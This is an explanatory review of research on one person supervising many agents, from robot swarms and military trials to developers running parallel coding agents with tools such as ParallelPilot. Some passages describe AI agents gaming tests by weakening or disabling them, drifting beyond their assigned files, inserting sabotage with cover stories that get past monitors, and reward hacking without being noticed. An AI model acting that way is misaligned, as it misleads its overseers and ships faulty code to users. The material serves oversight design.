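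It may help to show the list only when the supervisor needs it. In an experiment with 22 people supervising a simulated ship-positioning system, support for detecting changes helped them recover from interruptions but raised their workload when there were no interruptions. St. John and Smallman reached a similar view from a simulated military mission, in which people did better when new messages appeared directly on the map than when they had to open them, although the messages added clutter. The researchers suggest that clutter may be worth accepting just after an interruption, when catching up is the main task, but not during ordinary monitoring. The engineer's screen could open a short list of changes after the engineer has spent a few minutes with one agent, then close it once the engineer has read it.

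### Showing plans, reasons and uncertainty

A list of changes tells the engineer what an agent has done. To judge whether agent 3 should be changing 41 files, the engineer also needs to know what it is trying to achieve. The transparency scheme that Chen and co-workers proposed in 2014, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, sets out three levels of such information. For agent 3, they might look like this:

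| Level | What the agent shows | Example from agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal and current action | Correcting the invoice date by rewriting all the code that handles dates |
| 2 | Its reasons | Several parts of the shop calculate dates in different ways |
| 3 | What it expects, how likely it is to succeed and what it is unsure of | About 20 more files to change; may conflict with the gift-card work |

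In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested the second level. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles, one crewed and two uncrewed, while watching camera images for threats. When there might be danger ahead, a software aide called RoboLeader suggested another route. Its suggestions were right 66% of the time, so a participant who accepted them all would be wrong about a third of the time.

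One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw the reason for it, such as fog on the road. A third saw the reason and when RoboLeader had received the information. Sixty people completed the first experiment, and another 16 dropped out or were excluded, including three who fell asleep.

In this first experiment, people knew about hazards on their current route but nothing about the alternative. Giving them the reason reduced complacency, which the researchers measured mainly by how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. Adding the time brought some of it back. Performance fell, and people's trust matched the aide's reliability less well.

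This result is awkward because a supervisor needs to know how old information is to recognise a stale belief. Wright and colleagues attribute the harm to ambiguity. A time shows how old a report is, but not whether it is too old to rely on. The engineer would have a similar problem with "plan last updated 10:12". "Agent 5 has changed two of these files since this plan" would be easier to use because it gives the consequence of the delay instead of its length. The experiment did not test that kind of wording.

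In a second experiment, people also received information about the alternative route. Seeing the aide's reasons now had little effect on complacency, probably because people could compare the routes themselves. Seeing the time still seemed to do harm, as people performed worse and decided faster. Quick decisions alone are weak evidence of complacency, since people also decide quickly when the choice is easy. Individual differences mattered more than in the first experiment.

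The US Army laboratory behind this work also tested the third level. People chose between two plans, one recommended by software, for defending a naval base with several unmanned vehicles. They were better at judging the software's advice when it showed its reasons as well as its plan. In a follow-up, people made even better decisions when it also showed the predicted results. It remained unclear whether adding a statement of uncertainty to those predictions helped further.

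Adding reasons and predictions to a display, like adding any other information, makes each check take longer, so more of the engineer's beliefs about the other agents go out of date. Showing reasons only when an agent asks for a decision or departs from its plan would take less of the engineer's time.

In a recent review of 240 documented practices for testing and evaluating AI systems, Richard and colleagues argue that AI agents increase their supervisors' workload because they are opaque, change over time and delegate work. The review found that established test methods assume people can supervise the system, but did not assess whether people can supervise AI agents. That would require experiments with people. It would also require a stable record of the agent's performance, because people cannot judge how far to rely on an agent whose performance keeps changing.

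The researchers decided when RoboLeader was right and what reasons it gave, but a language-model agent generates its own reasons, which may not be what drove its actions. Wright's first experiment suggests that reasons help people reject bad advice when they have little other information. Mistaken but plausible reasons could just as easily persuade the engineer to accept bad advice.

### Which display for which error

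A list of changes could prevent previous-state errors or cause them. The newest entry for agent 6 gives the right answer, but an older entry for the image library may still be visible a few lines below, and each glance at it could strengthen the outdated memory. CHEX turned a row grey once the person reported the change. A list for coding agents could grey out all but the latest entry for each agent. The CHEX experiments can't show whether this would work, because people reported changes but never had to recall current values.

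Lists of changes help most with stale beliefs. If agent 1 stops to ask its question while the engineer is busy with agent 5, the list makes the change hard to miss afterwards. It doesn't help during those four minutes, so a change that can't wait needs an alert. But every alert interrupts the engineer again, and St. John and Smallman object to pop-up windows because they demand attention even when the change is unimportant. The engineer might reserve alerts for questions about deleting data or taking payments, and let the rest wait in the list.

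Replay can't correct a hidden-state error, because playing events back at 20 times normal speed would still show only "running" in agent 3's row. A display of the agent's plan and reasons could reveal the drift if the engineer reads it and the agent describes its work accurately.

A simple rule could also reveal such a problem without relying on the agent's own account. St. John and Smallman recommend "trip wires", rules that flag a change when a value crosses a limit. The engineer's screen could flag any agent that edits files outside its assigned task, which would have put agent 3 on the list long before its 41st file. The rule would sometimes flag agent 5 as well, since a gift-card option legitimately touches many parts of the shop. It would then be worth reading each agent's reasons to decide which of the two had gone too far.

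## Field trials and swarm studies with large robot teams

In November 2021, at a US Army training site built like a small town, one person at a time directed about a hundred drones and ground robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Nobody could read the reasons that a hundred agents give for their actions, though an engineer can do so for six.

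The trial was the final field exercise of OFFSET, a robot-swarm programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate much of their own movement. The robots searched the town for markers that stood for bombs, enemies and useful information, then tried to find and secure an important target. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and could not see the real vehicles.

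Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system, had worked on the project for four years, and used its interface for several hours a week.

On 16 November, when visitors came to watch, the team laid out 91 real vehicles, and the commander launched 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, at least 12 of which must have been simulated. They may not all have been moving at once, because a drone's battery lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and the simulated enemies soon put many vehicles out of action. The next day, more than 100 vehicles had orders at the same time, but all of them were simulated.

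Adams and colleagues say that the commanders completed their missions, but give no mission scores. On the last afternoon, a commander ordered five drones to disable a fortified target together, but only one took off.

### Eight orders instead of 91 robots

The commanders could manage this many vehicles because they mostly gave orders to groups. A typical order was to survey a building. Software chose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take its place. The team also prepared plans containing many such orders, and a commander could launch a whole stage at once.

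The opening plan on the visitors' day contained eight orders, so the commander began with eight activities to follow instead of 91 vehicles. Eight is within the range people managed in the simulator studies of fan-out. In a statement from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback, who chooses a play and makes small adjustments to it.

The display helped the commander follow the mission and notice exceptions. One panel listed the current orders and another the known hazards. The system played a sound when an enemy disabled a vehicle, and a synthetic voice announced when an order failed. The commander had to point at a vehicle to learn about it individually.

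Other OFFSET researchers designed orders that don't refer to individual robots. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the user draws on a touchscreen to show where the swarm should concentrate, and the robots spread out to match. The same drawing works for a swarm of any size. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) argues that this spares the operator from managing each robot, but leaves tests of the operator's mental load to future work.

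The commander at the training site also had a lot of help. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger, revived disabled drones and ran the software that passed on orders. One team member told the commander which plans and orders to issue. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its work among five roles, including a commander who did not direct the swarm, a swarm operator and a "swarm health engineer". An engineer running coding agents with the same support would have one colleague to choose the agents' tasks and another to restart agents that got stuck.

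### What the overload figure measures

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload from a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone, and a noise meter. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined estimates of mental, physical, listening, speaking and visual load into one score. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3%, reached that threshold.

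The commanders couldn't wear an eye tracker with the headset, so the researchers filled in the visual part of the score with an average from a model of one person supervising one large drone. The average stayed the same even when a commander was searching a crowded display, and one of the two commanders rated visual work as the largest part of the load. The noise meter also failed most of the time, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values around the average.

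Other errors probably pushed the score up. Stress raises heart and breathing rates, which the algorithm could misclassify as physical effort. The commanders' own ratings were usually lower than the estimates. The true rate of overload could therefore be higher or lower than 3%.

The rate also varied a good deal between shifts. The percentages below come from the counts that Adams and colleagues give for each shift.

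| Shift | Vehicles available | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 pm, in a hotel because of rain | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 16 November, visitors' day | 91 real, later joined by 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, noon, with network failures | Changed repeatedly, with up to 125 simulated | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 1:30 pm, with two commanders | 140 real and 50 simulated | None, for the one commander measured |

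The shift with the fewest vehicles had the highest of these rates. The comparison is rough, because different people were in command and microphone data were missing for the first and last shifts. Still, overload didn't depend only on the number of vehicles.

The longest stretch of overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds on 17 November, while the network kept failing and the commander struggled to issue orders. At most 30 simulated vehicles were involved. About half an hour later, more than 100 simulated vehicles had orders, but the estimated workload stayed mostly in the normal range.

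### Directing robots without knowing their states

Checking the status of individual vehicles was much harder than launching groups. The highest estimate on the visitors' day came as the commander tried to work out which vehicles were still blocked, and whether returning vehicles had finished their work or been disabled. The longest overload that day came as the commander tried to determine how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries.

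Choosing vehicles by hand was also difficult. The software sometimes assigned real and simulated vehicles to the same order, which could launch a real drone near the safety crew. The commander then had to pick out the simulated ones one by one. One commander said this left no attention for higher-level tasks.

At another point, the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date. The commanders kept giving orders, although they knew the display was wrong. "We were flying blind," one said. They knew not to trust the old positions, but they didn't know where the vehicles were.

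Adams and colleagues did not test what the commanders knew about each vehicle. IEEE Spectrum reported that one person can "effectively manage" more than 100 vehicles, which is a fair description of directing them with a team's support but does not mean that the person knows the state of each one. A future trial could use SAGAT to ask commanders about several randomly chosen vehicles as well as about the groups. It should also include more commanders, including some who did not help build the system.

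### One map for fourteen robots

MAGIC 2010, an earlier competition held in Adelaide, gives some idea of what happens when operators have to follow robots separately. Teams of robots had to map a 500 by 500 metre area and deal with simulated bombs. Each team could use two operators, but lost points for the time the operators spent interacting with the robots.

The University of Michigan won with 14 robots. *Exploration and Mapping with Autonomous Robot Teams* reports that an early version of the team's system gave operators a separate map for each robot, and the team found that they could not effectively handle more than five or six robots. The final version combined the maps into one, which allowed operators to supervise more robots. This evidence comes from the team's experience during development, not a controlled comparison, so practice and other improvements may also have helped.

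The shared map could reveal some hidden states. Robots sometimes got stuck on cable conduits without detecting it, which made their estimates of their own positions wrong and could distort the map. An operator who saw a distortion could undo the software's recent matches between pieces of the map until the distortion disappeared, then line up two pieces by hand. The software added two or three matches a second, too many for anyone to check individually.

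After the competition, the operator repeated the work using the recorded data and made 175 corrections, about two a minute. Most came in bursts, so the average understates the operator's peak workload. The replay was also less stressful than the competition.

The runner-up, the University of Pennsylvania, took a similar approach to managing operators' attention. *The University of Pennsylvania MAGIC 2010 multi-robot unmanned vehicle system* describes a control station that combined information from the robots to direct operators to new threats.

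The engineer's closest equivalent to Michigan's map would be a single view of the shop's code showing which agent has changed each file.

### Testing what people know about a swarm

*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for measuring an operator's awareness of a swarm. Researchers first work out what the operator needs to know, then write questions about it and design the interface, and finally test whether the answers predict performance.

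In one study, 31 people each helped 20 simulated robots find a target. The robots couldn't detect certain hazards, so participants marked dangerous squares on a tablet and could swipe to push nearby robots in a direction. The hazards appeared in scattered places, moved around or spread. Each person did a five-minute task with each kind of hazard, then repeated all three. The researchers measured awareness with SAGAT, asking 14 questions at each of two pauses per task, and with SART ratings at the end.

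The main measure of performance was the distance between the target and the centre of the robots still working. With scattered hazards, the median distance fell from 7.8 metres in the first round to 2.5 in the second. With moving hazards, it rose from 2.4 to 9.5, and with spreading hazards it did not change significantly. Overall scores on the awareness questions did not change significantly either. Wattearachchi and colleagues conclude that people could learn to use the interface, but only the results with scattered hazards clearly support this.

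In the second round, people who answered more questions correctly tended to get their robots closer to the target (the correlation between correct answers and distance was −0.61). Their ratings of their own awareness did not correlate with distance. The researchers chose to analyse the second round partly because it had more significant correlations, so the link may be weaker than it looks.

They also report a correlation of −0.51 between the test scores and the self-ratings, and describe this as agreement. But a negative correlation means that people with higher test scores tended to rate their own awareness lower, so either the sign or the interpretation must be wrong.

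The framework tests something the OFFSET trial did not, but it mostly concerns the group as a whole. Participants needed to know where the working robots were, how many were near the target and where robots had broken down. They didn't need to tell the robots apart, because any of the 20 could reach the target.

### When a swarm grows or shrinks

In the field, the number of robots changes as some fail and others join. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments on such changes. People watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and they had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

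In the first experiment, 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number of drones stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16.

After a small decrease in swarm size, people generally rated their workload at least as high as when the swarm had already been that size, and after a small increase, they rated it the same or lower. Hunt and colleagues suggest that some of the strain from a larger swarm persists, and that small increases help people adjust. These workload differences disappeared with changes of eight or more, which the researchers attribute to a mental "reset". But accuracy fell after these larger increases and improved slightly after larger decreases.

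The evidence for a reset is weak. Hunt and colleagues report no significance tests for these patterns. They also predicted that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level, and they count this prediction as supported even though the differences shrank.

The whole pattern in the ratings could have a simpler explanation than lasting strain. Someone who has just answered "5" may give nearly the same answer when the next swarm is only slightly smaller, then change it properly when the difference is obvious. The researchers' suggestion that designers might use large changes to "shock" operators out of the strain therefore seems premature.

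An engineer who pauses one of six agents might likewise report little relief at first. Counting the questions that go unanswered would be a better test of whether the pause helped. Adding an agent also differs from adding a drone to a clip, because the engineer has to learn the new agent's job.

### What a summary of a group hides

A supervisor who follows groups of robots has to rely on summaries, which can hide a single failure. Suppose 100 robots each search ten rooms an hour. If one stops, the average falls only from 10 to 9.9. Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need access to individual robots to diagnose faults.

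A supervisor can also miss a slow drift of the whole group. If every robot gradually searches less thoroughly, none stands out from the rest, and software that detects unusual robots will flag nothing. To notice the drift, the supervisor would have to compare the robots' behavior with the original goal or an earlier record.

A fault can also affect one part of a group. On 17 November, drones of one older model began falling soon after launch, probably because of the wind. The commander's display gave totals for aerial and ground vehicles, but a lower drone total wouldn't show that the losses came from one model. The display had also stopped receiving updates, and the commander couldn't order those drones back until the updates resumed.

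Summaries do less harm when robots are interchangeable, because if one drone can't survey a wall, another can. A supervisor can also learn about the group from a sample. If ten of 100 robots have the same fault, a supervisor who closely checks ten at random has about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the faulty ones. If all 100 have drifted in the same way, a careful check of any one could reveal it.

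The engineer's agents do different jobs, so neither advantage applies. A count of "five of six agents on course" means a minor delay if the sixth is writing help pages, but a possible disaster if it is moving customer records. The count also leaves out conflicts between agents, such as the one between agents 3 and 5. The engineer learns almost nothing about the database from looking closely at agent 4's help pages.

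Some coding work is more like a swarm's work. The engineer could replace agent 6 with twelve agents that each update one library and run the same tests. It would then make sense to give them all one order and watch a single row that shows "nine finished, two running, one failed", with the name of the failed library beside it. The engineer would still need to check a few of the finished updates, in case the agents had passed by switching off the tests that failed.

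## Studies of developers who supervise several coding agents

In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once, before building ParallelPilot, a tool to help with this work. All 14 worked in the same research organisation at Microsoft, and half were PhD interns. They had more practice than most programmers, as ten had run agents in parallel more than 30 times and the other four had done so at least ten times.

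On average, the 14 developers estimated that 45% of their coding involved several agents at once, 49% a single agent and 6% no AI. Eight of them usually ran three agents, and most ran between two and four. Their highest numbers of simultaneous agents ranged from three to eight, although one developer also described handing small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud.

Most of the developers started a second agent because they were waiting for the first. One found that with five or six agents running, they were nearly always answering an agent's question or redirecting its work, and it felt like full-time coding again.

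The developers chose to run three agents themselves, so three is not a measured limit. But three agents are much easier to supervise than six. In the earlier example, with 30-second checks and each agent changing state every five minutes, about 25% of the engineer's beliefs about six agents were stale, or about 1.5 agents at any moment. With three agents, the engineer checks each one twice as often, so the stale share falls to 14%, or about 0.4 of an agent.

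Companies describe much larger operations. Cursor, which sells coding agents, reported that running them in parallel doubled a customer's weekly output of code changes. It also said that the agents had reduced an 18-month migration to a job for one engineer running many of them. Such reports describe the output but not how much the engineer knew about each agent.

### What the developers lost track of

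All 14 developers said keeping several agents going took extra effort. They didn't notice when agents had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and they lost track of which task was in which window. After concentrating on a single agent for a while, one developer could neither remember nor find the instructions they had given another.

Forgetting an instruction may be worse than mixing up agent 6's libraries. If the engineer forgets what agent 3 was supposed to do, they can't tell that it has strayed from its instructions, even if they can see everything it is doing.

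The developers stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took much longer than expected. One deployment, for example, should have taken two or three minutes and was still running after ten. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but developers missed them most consistently. The tools may be part of the cause. Many developers watched for a spinning symbol to stop, which presumably happens both when an agent has finished and when it needs an answer.

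Extra screens didn't solve the problem of keeping track of several agents. Ten of the 14 developers arranged their windows so that they could see every agent at a glance, although some windows became too small to read in detail. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. Both groups missed changes in the agents' states when they turned to something else, even briefly.

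Most developers also tried to give themselves less to track. Eleven divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's code. One had found that when agents did overlapping work, reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one after another. This suggests the engineer should have waited for agent 3 to finish with the checkout before starting agent 5. Seven developers kept text files of what each agent had decided and done. These files can prevent previous-state errors as long as somebody keeps them current. But one developer reported reading many of these files and not looking at the code.

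### A tool that raised output

ParallelPilot has three parts. A planning page analyzes the tasks and the code, warns when two tasks would change the same file or one depends on another's result, and proposes an agent for each task. A logger keeps a full record of each agent's work along with two shorter versions. A dashboard shows a card for each agent with its status, the files it has touched and a one-line summary. The card blinks if the agent has been inactive for a long time, hits an error or asks a question. When an agent reports that it has finished, the developer has to confirm the result before the task counts as done.

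In August 2026, Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 people from their own company, 15 of whom rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each person worked on a dating application and a shopping application for up to 20 minutes each, using ParallelPilot for one and only GitHub Copilot, an ordinary coding assistant, for the other. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of tools with projects.

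Each project had six small tasks. Two changed the same file, one depended on another's result, and one required a decision about how the product should work. These are the situations in which parallel agents interfere with each other.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
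| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Noticed when an agent finished, stalled or needed input | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 | Narrowly missed |
| Felt in control of the agents | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Succeeded in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| Trusted the output | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |

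The last six rows are people's own ratings from 1 to 7. The correction accounts for the number of comparisons, because a researcher who makes many will find some differences by chance.

Output per minute rose by 63% with ParallelPilot. The researchers took this figure from logs and recordings, so participants' wish to please their colleagues can't explain it. The experiment may have understated the benefit, because 14 of the 16 participants finished all six tasks with ParallelPilot and had nothing left to do. Also, six of the eight who used it first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, for instance by asking Copilot which tasks would change the same files.

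It is less clear that people produced more because they kept better track of their agents. Larger improvements in people's ratings of planning and coordination correlated with larger gains in tasks completed (0.55) and tasks per minute (0.62). Improvements in the monitoring ratings did not correlate significantly with either gain, only with how efficient people felt. Sixteen people are too few to settle this, and the researchers did not correct these correlations for multiple tests. But the pattern suggests that much of the extra output came from dividing the work better before the agents started. A capable language model also wrote the plans and the agents' starting instructions, which could have raised output by itself.

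The number of agents people used may have risen to about three because the planning page proposed three by default. People also expected to be comfortable with 4.0 agents in future with ParallelPilot, compared with 2.6 without it. These forecasts need testing, because people in Smallman and St. John's work on change detection identified fewer changes than they had expected to.

### Knowing that an agent is busy

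The two awareness ratings that rose most concern facts that the dashboard announces: who has finished, who needs help and how far the whole project has got. The rating for knowing what each agent was working on rose by only about one point. This difference was just significant at the 0.05 level before correction (p = 0.044) but not after it (p = 0.057).

All three ratings measure how aware people felt. Nobody tested what they knew, as SAGAT would, so the ratings have the same weakness as SART and other self-ratings. Someone who has just finished all six tasks may also feel, looking back, that they knew what was going on.

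An engineer could know exactly which agents were busy and still miss the most important fact about agent 3. On ParallelPilot's dashboard, agent 1's card would blink because it has asked a question, and agent 2's probably would too, because every failed test produces an error. Agent 3's card would stay a steady blue because it has asked nothing, failed at nothing and never paused. The list of files would be a clue, but only if the engineer wondered why it was so long.

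Software can usually detect from a log whether an agent is busy. To judge whether the agent's work is right, the engineer has to remember the goal, read the changes and predict what they will do in the running shop. In Endsley's terms, the dashboard mostly helps with perception, and the engineer still has to do most of the comprehension and projection.

Long and colleagues counted a task as complete after a light check that the code contained the change, and they didn't require participants to review code. They also didn't measure how well participants could tell good work from bad. When asked which set-up made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

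Review time would also reduce the speed advantage. At the measured rates, each task took about 2.2 minutes with ParallelPilot and 3.7 minutes without. If each task then needed five minutes of review, the totals would be 7.2 and 8.7 minutes, and the advantage would fall from 63% to about 20%. With ten minutes of review, it would be about 12%.

Long and colleagues cite *Coding with "Enemy"* (Ye, Zou and colleagues, 2026), in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted sabotage, and 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitor gave an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. If the two figures are comparable, the warnings helped a great deal. Developers most often let the code through because they had barely reviewed it. In other cases, the agent had offered a plausible cover story. An agent that drifts by accident might be easier to catch, because it wouldn't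 be hiding anything.

### Why people felt no more in control

Participants noticed far more often that an agent needed them, but surprisingly, they felt hardly any better at controlling the agents. This may be partly because the study had only 16 participants, too few to reliably detect a modest improvement. The tasks were also short and clearly written, so participants had few occasions to correct an agent's course.

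Long and colleagues think that people can know when to step in without knowing how. A blinking card directs the engineer to agent 2's log, but the engineer still has to work out why nine repairs failed. One participant noticed that they tended to keep going and ask the agents fewer questions when the plan was on the screen.

ParallelPilot may also have taken away some useful practice. Two participants said that in their usual way of working, switching to an agent made them reconstruct what it was doing, which strengthened their memory of it. They needed to do this less with ParallelPilot. One person described the change as "giving up my internal representation", and another said they had ended up not thinking as hard.

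Models of rehearsal would predict this. Suppose an engineer opens agent 3's session every five minutes for half an hour and notes its approach each time. According to the ACT-R equation, this engineer's odds of recalling the approach five minutes after the last look are about nine times those of an engineer who looked once, half an hour ago, and has since seen only "running" on the dashboard. With the dashboard, participants' average rating of the mental effort of tracking fell from 4.63 to 2.75, but the second engineer knows less about agent 3 when it needs correcting.

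The difficulty may also lie with the agents. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed a developer who had found that an agent doesn't get back on track when somebody corrects it halfway. The developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. If that is common, no display could do much to help people redirect agents, though one could show them sooner that they need to start again.

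### How developers oversee an agent

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, twelve of them from the researchers' own company. The study wasn't specifically about running agents in parallel, but it gives a fuller account of how people check an agent's work. The developers did four kinds of oversight:

- **Setting limits in advance.** They wrote standing instructions and adjusted the agent's settings, for example by listing things it must never delete.
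- **Planning with the agent.** They agreed on an approach and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately.
- **Watching the agent work.** They looked at its log or its written reasoning and stopped it if necessary.
- **Reviewing the result.** They read the changes, ran tests and asked for repairs.

The list follows the order of the interview questions, which covered what people did before, during and after a task, but developers talked most about reviewing results. They rarely watched an agent work, and most never looked for its reasoning. When they noticed trouble during a run, they often did so from an indirect sign, such as a task taking unusually long.

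Most situation-awareness research studies people who watch a changing situation, but these developers mostly didn't watch their agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers didn't need to, because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. That was in 2025, and an agent that runs for hours has more time to drift from its task and do damage. If the engineer had told agent 3 in advance to ask before changing any file outside the invoice code, that limit could have stopped it much earlier than a glance at its status.

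Developers reviewing agents' code found it slower to understand than their own, and one spent quite some time working out how to change a font size. They also had to restart the review after each repair, because the agent might have changed something else. In the fan-out formula, every failed repair adds to the interaction time, which reduces the number of agents one person can supervise.

To save time, the developers used four shortcuts. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

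| Shortcut | Why people use it | How it could mislead the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the plan as an account of what the agent did | A plan is much quicker to read than code | Agent 3's plan mentions only the invoice date |
| Taking passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Test results are easy to check | Agent 2 gets the payment test to pass by weakening the test |
| Skimming the changes and the agent's explanation | There is too much to read | All 41 files look tidy, but one breaks the expiry check on gift cards |
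| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer can't judge the answer | An engineer new to databases accepts agent 1's reason for deleting the old table |

Developers differed in how closely they checked their agents' work. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know how the code worked. Others were strict about production software but let agents run freely on prototypes. Another asked two different agents the same question and felt safer when they agreed, though agreement is weaker evidence if the two agents tend to make the same mistakes.

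Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to work that nobody could check completely. The amount of output agents produce supports this view. Anthropic reported in 2026, according to Long and colleagues, that a single user task leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words from its Claude model. At an ordinary reading speed, a developer would need about 13 minutes per task just to read that output, before judging any of it.

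Relying on tests is reasonable if the tests are good, but the faults they miss add up when several agents are working. Suppose the engineer's six agents finish 30 changes a day, 10% of the changes contain a serious fault, and the tests catch 70% of the faults. Three changes a day are faulty, and about one passes. More may pass if the agents write their own tests, because an agent that has misunderstood a task can repeat the misunderstanding in the test. One developer thought nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. The engineer would then have to review the tests as carefully as other people review code.

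### Agents that work for hours

The longer an agent works alone, the less a supervisor can learn from its plan about what it did. *Atlas* (2026) reports interviews with twelve people who use coding agents for research in fields such as machine learning, economics and neuroscience. Participants said that their written plans didn't fully specify the choices an agent would make, and that after a run they had to reconstruct how those choices related to the research question. Someone who treated the plan as a record of the work would miss the choices it left out.

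One researcher spent one to three hours making sense of the results of agent runs that typically lasted one to four hours. A research engineer spent half an hour to two hours doing the same after runs of one to eight hours.

These times give a rough estimate of fan-out if the run counts as neglect time and the reconstruction as interaction time. If the longest runs also took the longest to understand, the researcher could supervise 4/3 + 1, or about 2.3 agents, and the research engineer 8/2 + 1, or five. Most of the developers in the ParallelPilot interviews ran two to four. The agreement may well be a coincidence, since the two groups did different work and nobody matched each run's length to the time needed to understand it. But the estimate shows that long runs don't automatically let one person supervise many agents, because longer runs can also leave more to understand.

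*Managing Multi-Agent Research Systems* (Kitano, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-week deployment of three research agents working at once. According to Long and colleagues, the users couldn't manage what the paper calls "overwhelming information", so the team sorted the agents' records into categories. Long and colleagues take this as confirmation that running agents in parallel adds to the burden of oversight. A study would have to compare the same people supervising one, two and three agents to show how much it adds, because the trouble could also come from how much each agent writes.

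*Human Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda on the forum LessWrong, similarly reports that its author and other researchers had trouble managing just a handful of agents. They also failed to notice when agents "reward hacked", meaning the agents got a good score without doing the intended work. We can't tell from an anecdote how common this is, but missing a reward hack is the same kind of mistake as accepting agent 2's repair because the payment test now passes.

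*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, by He, Kim and colleagues, describes a prototype that lets people inspect and change the intermediate steps of a plan that several agents carry out. They conclude from a user study that people can supervise such plans effectively, and that whether the supervision is worthwhile depends on the effort, the control gained and the risk. On that basis, the engineer would probably read agent 1's steps before it touches customer records and leave agent 4's help pages until the end.

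### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic about the long run. They argue that people need attention, skill and an up-to-date understanding of the work to oversee an agent, and that using agents weakens all three.

These studies start from the many requests for approval that agents make. An engineer who has approved forty harmless actions is likely to give the forty-first less thought, even though it may delete a database table. The agents also do the routine work that used to keep the engineer in practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because people who have lost practice still have to take over in the hardest cases.

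Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that produce confident summaries and simple plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. They present this as a risk and support it mainly with research on chatbots that flatter their users.

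The evidence that supervising agents reduces skill is still thin. One study they cite found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but essay writing is very different from supervising six agents. They also cite the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues found, but those interviews can't show a decline, because the researchers spoke to each developer only once and programmers trusted passed tests long before they had agents. This support also isn't fully independent, since Samir Passi is an author of both papers.

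The ParallelPilot tool greatly reduced the effort of tracking agents and the disruption of switching between them, while people's sense of control stayed about the same. This suggests that poor interfaces cause some of the burden, which better ones can remove. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary, but object that tools alone can't eliminate the fatigue of long sessions, and that even a good explanation needs an alert and skilled reader.

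A 20-minute task can't test that objection, because nobody loses a skill that quickly and few people tire of approving things so soon. Some participants said they were thinking less hard, which is the sort of change that Mitchell and colleagues worry about, but a feeling during one short session could mean only that the tool had taken over some tedious work. It would matter more if the same people caught fewer mistakes after six months.

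Several remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would suit the engineer. Before reading agent 1's recommendation, the engineer could decide whether the old table should be removed, so that the recommendation doesn't influence the decision. Agent 6 could present a finished group of library updates for one careful review instead of asking about each one. The engineer could also do some of the work without agents every week to stay in practice. Each of these takes time, and people may dislike them. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users tend to prefer systems that let them rely on the AI too much.

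One of their proposals would also help to settle the dispute. A team could plant known errors in agents' work and record how many the supervisor catches, as long as somebody removes the missed ones before the code goes live. This would measure the supervisor's ability to judge an agent's work, which neither the ParallelPilot ratings nor the interviews did. But it would take a fair number of people. If one engineer catches seven of ten planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so a second test with ten errors six months later would reveal only a drastic decline. With 20 engineers and ten errors each, a fall from 70% to 50% would probably show. If half of them used a dashboard and half didn't, the team could also find out whether the dashboard preserves their judgement or makes it decline faster.
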